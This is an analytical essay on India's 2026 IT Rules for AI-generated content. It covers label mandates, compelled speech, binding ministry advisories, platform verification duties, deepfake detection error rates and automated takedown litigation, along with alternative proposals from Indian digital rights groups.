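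Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel would have struck it down, while Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it, reading it as not restricting satire, parody or opinion. In September 2024 a third judge, Justice A. S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel. He found the amendment's undefined words vague and overbroad, and did not think a narrow reading could save them. SFLC.in (2026) reported that an appeal was pending before the Supreme Court.

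Gokhale's reading in effect assured people that satire was safe, although the rule did not mention it. The majority did not accept that this assurance fixed the rule's vague wording, which helps the comedian in one respect. A similar assurance in a ministry FAQ would be even weaker.

But the two rules differ in ways that favour the ministry. The 2023 amendment made the government the judge of claims about itself, whereas the 2026 prohibition protects any real person and does not depend on a government unit's finding. "Likely to deceive" is also a more familiar legal standard than "misleading". Indian trade mark law has used the phrase for decades, and courts apply it by asking whether an ordinary buyer with an imperfect memory would likely be deceived. A court would therefore probably uphold the prohibition and interpret it narrowly. A narrow interpretation would protect a comedian who can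 afford to go to court, but it would do less for one whose recording a platform has quietly removed.

An express exemption would be safer. WITNESS proposed one for artistic and satirical uses that "clearly communicate their context", which would protect the labelled recording but perhaps not a deadpan one. It cited Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as a model. That article still requires disclosure for evidently satirical or artistic work, but allows it to be made in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

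### Whether a label is compelled speech

*Compelled speech* is expression that the state forces on someone, such as a pledge they must recite or a government notice they must print. Freedom of speech usually includes some freedom to stay silent, so forcing someone to speak can violate it even if the state doesn't ban any speech.

IFF objected that the 2025 draft would make creators label their own work, whatever the context, with a statement whose content the state decides. It compared this to the censorship of cinema and streaming services. India's anti-smoking rules are a useful parallel because they require a health warning on screen while a character smokes. In 2013 Woody Allen kept *Blue Jasmine* out of Indian cinemas rather than accept such warnings in the film.

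The argument is much stronger against visible labels than against hidden identifiers. Viewers read a label as part of the picture, but a code that only software reads conveys nothing to them, much like a camera's serial number. The objection to the hidden code is therefore mainly about privacy, though it becomes a speech issue if a platform reads the code and automatically displays a notice that the creator considers false. The 2025 draft blurred the difference between labels and hidden codes by requiring even metadata to be visible or audible, while the final rules treat labels and metadata as separate duties.

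Two Supreme Court decisions bear on the visible label. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), a school had expelled three Jehovah's Witness children who stood respectfully for the national anthem but would not sing it. The court ordered the school to take them back. It found that the expulsion violated their freedom of speech as well as religion, so Indian law protects a refusal to speak.

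In *Bijoe Emmanuel*, however, the state had relied on departmental circulars with no statutory force, and only a "law" can restrict speech under Article 19(2). SFLC.in cites the case for this point when objecting to the proposal to make ministry advisories binding. It would therefore have been a good precedent against a compulsory label under the 2024 advisories. The precedent is less useful against the 2026 rules, which the ministry made under an Act of Parliament, unless a court finds that they exceed that Act.

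*Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999) is a harder precedent for IFF. Cinema owners objected to laws that made them show government-approved educational and news films with their features. The court upheld the laws, reasoning that a duty to carry a message does not violate free speech if the message helps people make informed decisions. It gave ingredient lists on food and health warnings on cigarettes as examples. It added that forcing someone to carry propaganda, or a partisan or distorted view, might be different.

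An accurate label on a cloned voice is much like an ingredient list, because it takes no political position and gives listeners a fact they need to judge what they hear. A court following the reasoning in *Motion Picture Association* would probably uphold such a label.

IFF's argument is strongest when the label would mislead. Under the 2025 draft, an "AI-generated" label on a genuine photograph whose lighting had been improved would have misled viewers about the photograph. The compelled-speech objection therefore depends largely on how broad the definition is, and the ministry weakened that objection by exempting ordinary editing.

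### The groups' own requests for labels

The best reply to IFF is that it has itself suggested labelling AI-generated media. Before the 2024 general election, IFF and SFLC.in wrote to Google, Meta, Snap, OpenAI and X about manipulated media. They also wrote to the Election Commission with Access Now, an international digital rights group that did not sign the company letters. Both sets of letters appear in SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024). Their suggestions included making AI-generated and manipulated media "clearly distinguishable for users and labelled as such".

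The letters to companies are consistent with the objection to compelled labels, because a platform that chooses to add a notice beside a post is not acting under state compulsion. The letter to the Election Commission is harder to reconcile with that objection because it asked a state body to direct platforms to act. The letter also did not define manipulated media or exempt satire, yet IFF later criticised the ministry's draft for covering satire.

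IFF therefore cannot consistently argue that all state-ordered labels are impermissible, but it can argue that this label was too large and that the draft required it on too much content. The letter to the Commission asked for "reasonable, proportionate, and effective" measures against risks to elections, which it said "may include" labels. It did not ask for a fixed size or a permanent identifier, and a letter does not need to be as precise as a legal rule.

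SFLC.in's positions are easier to reconcile. It criticised the draft's breadth, rigidity and legal authority, but it has continued to support labels in elections, as its praise for the Commission's 2025 advisory shows.

### The proposal for continuous labels

The ministry proposed in April 2026 that the label stay on screen throughout the content, only two months after it dropped the ten percent rule. The proposal is sensible because people often start watching a video in the middle, and anyone can cut an excerpt that leaves out a notice at the beginning.

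IFF objected that platforms lose control of a video once users download, modify and share it elsewhere. CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules* also reports IFF's warning that automated takedowns for missing labels could violate free speech. IFF argued that repeated changes during an open consultation cause "consultation fatigue". More than 5,000 people had commented by the deadline, according to IFF.

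SFLC.in raised its objection about screenshots here too, and asked the ministry to specify technical standards such as C2PA. The objection is sound for metadata but weak for a label that is part of the picture, because a screenshot copies the label and removing it requires cropping or editing the image.

A more serious problem is that "content" could mean either the synthetic material or the whole work containing it. Suppose a ninety-minute documentary includes a two-minute synthetic reconstruction. A continuous label is reasonable and probably helpful if "content" means only the reconstruction, but if it means the whole film, viewers would also see an AI notice over eighty-eight minutes of genuine footage. That would bring back both the misleading label that the February exemptions had mostly removed and IFF's best argument under *Motion Picture Association*. The ministry could avoid this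 by requiring the label only while synthetic material is on screen.

The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The August Hindustan Times report covered only the duty to follow advisories, so the February standard of "prominent visibility" still applies.

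## Legal authority and the duty on platforms to check content

Critics questioned whether the ministry had the power to require labels, first in the advisories and then in the rules. Without that power, the requirement would be unlawful even if the labels were accurate. Critics also object that platforms must check what users declare about their own posts, and may lose the safe harbour if they handle those declarations badly.

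### Whether an advisory binds anyone

On 26 December 2023 the ministry sent intermediaries an advisory on deepfakes, telling them to align their terms of use with rule 3(1)(b), which lists what users may not post. IFF replied with a letter warning of arbitrary censorship, asking for extensive public consultation and cautioning against relying only on automated monitoring, according to Digital Watch's *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry’s deepfake advisory*.

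Apar Gupta, IFF's founder, argued in The Hindu in March 2024 that companies comply with advisories even though the IT Act does not define the term. He signed the article as an advocate. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, agreed that advisories have no statutory force and can only explain existing law.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, replied that the letter of 1 March was only advice. He added that it did not apply to startups, and that companies could protect themselves from liability by seeking permission before releasing untested AI. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to offer that protection.

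The ministry's own language makes the minister's reply hard to accept. The letter asked companies to comply "with immediate effect" and to report to MeitY within 15 days on what they had done. In February 2024, Chandrasekhar had also told the upper house of parliament that the December advisory was issued to enforce "100% compliance", and described it as "directing" intermediaries (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The 15 March replacement dropped the status report and the permission requirement but still demanded immediate compliance.

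Gupta is right about the law, but an advisory with no penalty of its own is hard to challenge in court, and a cautious company will follow it anyway.

Rule 3(4) of the draft of 30 March 2026 would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, clarifications, codes of practice and similar documents to keep their safe harbour, according to South First's *‘Digital authoritarianism’ threatens free speech* (2026). The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, investors, academics and rights groups, objected in *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that this "collapses the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference".

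The ministry's best support is section 79 itself, which requires intermediaries to observe guidelines that the government "may prescribe". However, the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules, and the government must lay rules before Parliament. A court could well decide that the ministry may not use one rule to give itself the power to make more rules by letter. Human Rights Watch notes that Indian courts have suspended parts of the IT Rules before, including the code of ethics for digital news, and the Madras High Court said the oversight system might rob the media of its independence.

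On 10 October 2026, the day of a large youth protest in Delhi, the ministry issued an advisory asking Meta to review its recommendation algorithms. According to Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, the ministry wanted Meta to avoid "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". Meta can currently decline such a request, at least on paper. Under rule 3(4), which does not appear to be in force as of early December 2026, Meta could lose its safe harbour for declining.

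### Whether an AI tool is an intermediary

The ministry's identifier duty applies to intermediaries, so it covers an AI company only if that company is an intermediary. SFLC.in argues that the companies behind ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude are not. An intermediary handles records on behalf of someone else, whereas these services generate the content. The Act separately defines an *originator* as a person who "sends, generates, stores or transmits" a message, and excludes intermediaries from that definition. SFLC.in concludes that Parliament would have to amend the Act before the ministry could regulate chatbots this way.

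The same definition also supports the counter-argument, because an originator includes anyone who "causes" a message to be generated, and a person who types a prompt does that. The AI company would then be providing a service with respect to the user's record, as an intermediary does. Search engines also count as intermediaries, although their software composes a page of results for every query.

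Treating a company as an intermediary works well for an app that brightens a user's photograph. It works less well for an image generator that turns eight words into a detailed street scene, because the company's model supplied nearly everything in the picture. A company may also be an intermediary for only some of its services. X, for example, hosts its users' posts and offers the chatbot Grok, and it could be an intermediary for the posts alone.

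Even if an image generator counts as an intermediary, it may not qualify for the safe harbour, because it does more than passively carry third-party information. A company that doesn't qualify has no protection to lose if it leaves out the identifier, so the ministry's scheme gives AI companies a reason to comply only if they have the safe harbour. SFLC.in thinks the rules cannot reach these companies, but IT for Change worries that the safe harbour could let them escape liability for harmful output by adding a label and some metadata, even though their choice of training data and their design decisions shape that output.

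If SFLC.in won this argument in court, the identifier duty would no longer apply to many AI tools. Social networks would still have to check uploads, since they are plainly intermediaries.

### From a user's declaration to a deemed failure

Rule 4(1A) requires significant social media intermediaries to check content. This would cover, for example, a resident's clip of police breaking up a march at night.

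1. The resident declares that the clip is not synthetic.
2. The platform uses "appropriate technical measures" to verify this. The footage is dark and compressed, and the software wrongly rates it as probably synthetic.
3. The platform decides whether to believe the resident or the software. If it accepts the software's result, it has to label the clip.
4. If a platform publishes a clip unlabelled and the clip really is synthetic, the rule may treat the platform as having failed in due diligence. This happens if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" the content.

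A platform's immunity depends largely on the word "knowingly". If it applies to all three verbs, as it more naturally does, a platform keeps its immunity after an honest mistake. If "failed to act upon" stands alone, a single missed deepfake might be enough to lose it. SFLC.in singled out those words and predicted that platforms would over-monitor and censor posts in advance. A column in ThePrint similarly warned that platforms might purge posts regardless of merit, because they could lose their immunity if they knew about synthetic content. Even under the more natural reading, a platform that has run the software is at risk, because a high score in its own logs can later look like evidence that it knew.

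The rule requires platforms to label flagged content, which critics of over-removal tend to overlook. The first harm to the resident is therefore a false "AI-generated" label on genuine footage, which the police could use to dismiss it. The platform has more reason to remove the clip if it suspects that the clip also falls into a prohibited category, such as a false depiction of an event that is likely to deceive, because a label does not make prohibited content lawful. As three WITNESS staff members described the incentive in Tech Policy Press, a platform that leaves up such content risks losing its safe harbour, while one that removes authentic content faces no penalty under the rules and need not notify the user or offer an appeal.

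One provision of the 2025 draft, however, appears to protect platforms. As WITNESS quotes it, the draft stated that removing synthetic content through "reasonable efforts" or after a complaint would not breach the conditions of section 79. Otherwise, a company that chooses what to remove might look like an editor and lose its protection under that section. But the clause protects platforms only when they remove content. The lawyer Shivam Jadaun, in Bar and Bench's *Twin amendments to India’s IT Rules*, argued that the existing rules already contained such a protection and that it encouraged censorship. WITNESS would have kept the clause for removals in good faith, with notice to the user, an appeal and public reporting. The ministry adopted none of those safeguards.

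Platforms do have reasons to leave posts up, since they earn money from them and removing them can bring threats. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose its safe harbour unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the brief removal of a reel of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Such pressure protects a prime minister much better than the resident with the night video.

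### What *Shreya Singhal* decided

Under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, an intermediary loses its protection if it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material and does not remove it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court interpreted this as knowledge from a court order or a government notification, so a user's complaint is not enough. The court reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook could not be expected to judge which of millions of requests were legitimate. It also limited such orders to the grounds in Article 19(2).

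IFF says the 2026 rules conflict with this judgment. In the statement printed by NewsClick, it objects that companies must use automated tools to prevent SGI that violates "any law for the time being in force", before any judge or official has complained. IFF says this turns neutral conduits into "active censors of speech". Jadaun described the 2025 draft as replacing actual knowledge with "constructive knowledge", meaning the law treats a company as knowing whatever its tools should have found.

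The ministry has two decent answers. First, *Shreya Singhal* was about liability for failing to remove content, whereas the declaration and labelling duties rest on the separate requirement of due diligence, and a labelled post stays online. Second, when the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the Sahyog portal in 2025, it held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 rules and did not simply carry over to the 2021 rules. X is still fighting the government over the portal.

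These answers are good enough for labels but much weaker for the filter. The Supreme Court thought sorting complaints was too much to ask of platforms, and deciding before publication whether a video breaks any Indian law is harder. WITNESS would limit advance filtering to material such as known images of child sexual abuse, which software can match against a list.

### How often detection goes wrong

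WITNESS's evidence on detection comes from two projects. Its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force examines suspect files from real disputes, including protests and conflicts, and its TRIED benchmark is a set of criteria for judging whether detection tools are useful in practice. WITNESS reports that results are inconsistent across file types and contexts, with "significant false-positive and false-negative rates", but gives no percentage in either its submission on the draft or its article on the final rules. The Force receives files whose authenticity people could not settle themselves, so its experience shows that tools fail on hard cases but is weak evidence about ordinary uploads.

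Even a fairly good detector can produce many wrong flags. The table shows the results for a million uploads checked by a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of synthetic uploads and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones.

| Synthetic uploads | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Synthetic uploads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% | 10,000 |
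| 500,000 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 5% | 50,000 |

In the middle row, the detector raises 135,000 flags, and a third of them are wrong. If AI-made content becomes more common, each flag is more likely to be correct, which supports the ministry's case. But the detector also misses more AI-made content. IT for Change cites research in which people judged unlabelled misinformation to be more accurate once a labelling system was in place, so each missed deepfake may seem somewhat more credible because other content is labelled.

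Better detection software would not settle the matter. WITNESS staff recount in Tech Policy Press that in late December 2025 someone used AI to sharpen an image of a protester facing security forces in Tehran. The scene was real, but the Iranian government pointed to the traces of AI and called the picture a fabrication. A detector would have been correct to report AI editing, but it could not have determined whether the editor acted in good faith, which matters because the Indian rules exempt good-faith improvements in clarity.

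### Deadlines, removals and court cases since February 2026

The final rules also shortened the time for removing unlawful content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. Freshfields lists a two-hour limit for high-risk material such as nudity. IFF says these limits rule out "any meaningful human review". WITNESS accepts fast removal for child abuse and intimate images but not for alleged defamation. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) notes that the three-hour rule formally respects *Shreya Singhal*, because an order still triggers the duty to remove content, but argues that such short deadlines change how enforcement works. Iyer's account supports IFF's prediction, as Meta has reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog so that they process orders without employee review.

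Most of the evidence on wrongful removals comes from another February change, to rule 4(4), which is not specific to AI content. Large platforms must now use automated tools to find and remove copies "exactly identical" to material they have already removed on official orders. Previously they only had to "endeavour" to use such tools. Vengattil and Kalra (2026) reported in *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to identical copies rather than to the number of legal requests.

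That total does not reveal how many of the removals were mistakes. Several users have gone to court over theirs:

- **LiveLaw**, a legal news site, lost two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. On 19 November the Delhi High Court issued notice on its petition, which also challenges mandatory automated blocking, as LiveLaw (2026) reported.
- **The Indian Youth Congress**, the youth wing of the main opposition party, challenged the validity of rule 4(4) on 25 November, according to Thapliyal (2026), in *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking*. Its blocked posts included a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation. It says they had only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, in common.

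If the Youth Congress has described its posts accurately, exact matching does not explain their removal well. Meta told the court on 3 December that the group should first have gone to the company's grievance officer (Hindustan Times, *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, 2026). Its lawyer added that the challenge to the law was between the petitioners and the central government (Biswas, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*, 2026). The next hearing is on 18 January (Sinha, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, 2026).

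Users often cannot find out who ordered a removal. Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, reports that an information request about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered. WITNESS's demand that users be notified now has some judicial support. In October 2026, a High Court held that notifying users is essential to natural justice, although the rules do not require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

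No court appears to have ruled on the duties to label, identify or verify SGI, and no platform appears to have lost its safe harbour over a missing label. The experience with rule 4(4) is relevant, though indirect, evidence. Software can recognise an exact copy much more easily than a deepfake, and the platform faces the same threat for failing at either. If the easier task has already produced disputed removals on this scale, the harder one probably will too.

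### What the groups would do instead

IFF wants a new framework to address the harm synthetic content does to vulnerable people. After the final rules were issued, it added that the government should regulate AI risks outside the safe harbour system. That would remove the main incentive to over-censor, but IFF's statements do not specify which duties would apply instead.

SFLC.in favours rules that target particular harms. A rule on sexual deepfakes, for example, could punish the people who make and spread them and give victims a remedy, without requiring anyone to classify ordinary photo filters. Platforms would still have to find the harmful items, but they would no longer have to check whether every upload was synthetic.

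WITNESS would put the first duty on the developers and deployers of AI systems, who would attach provenance data when their tools create or alter a file. Platforms would preserve and display that data, and would not be liable when a file arrived without any. This would help the resident with the night video, because nobody would have to guess from the pixels whether AI was used. Forgers could still choose tools that attach no data, and WITNESS accepts that detection tools would play a supporting role.

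IT for Change is more concerned with how far harmful content spreads. It would keep labels and detection but add "circuit breakers" that slow the spread of harmful synthetic posts, limits on repeat offenders, audits of recommendation algorithms, and trained human moderators who know the local language and context. For a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake, slowing the spread could matter more than any label. But the proposal needs a rule about who may decide that a post is harmful and trigger a circuit breaker, because officials with that power could easily use it to quieten protests. The ministry's October advisory to Meta, which also concerned recommendation algorithms, arrived on the day of a protest against the country's chief election official.
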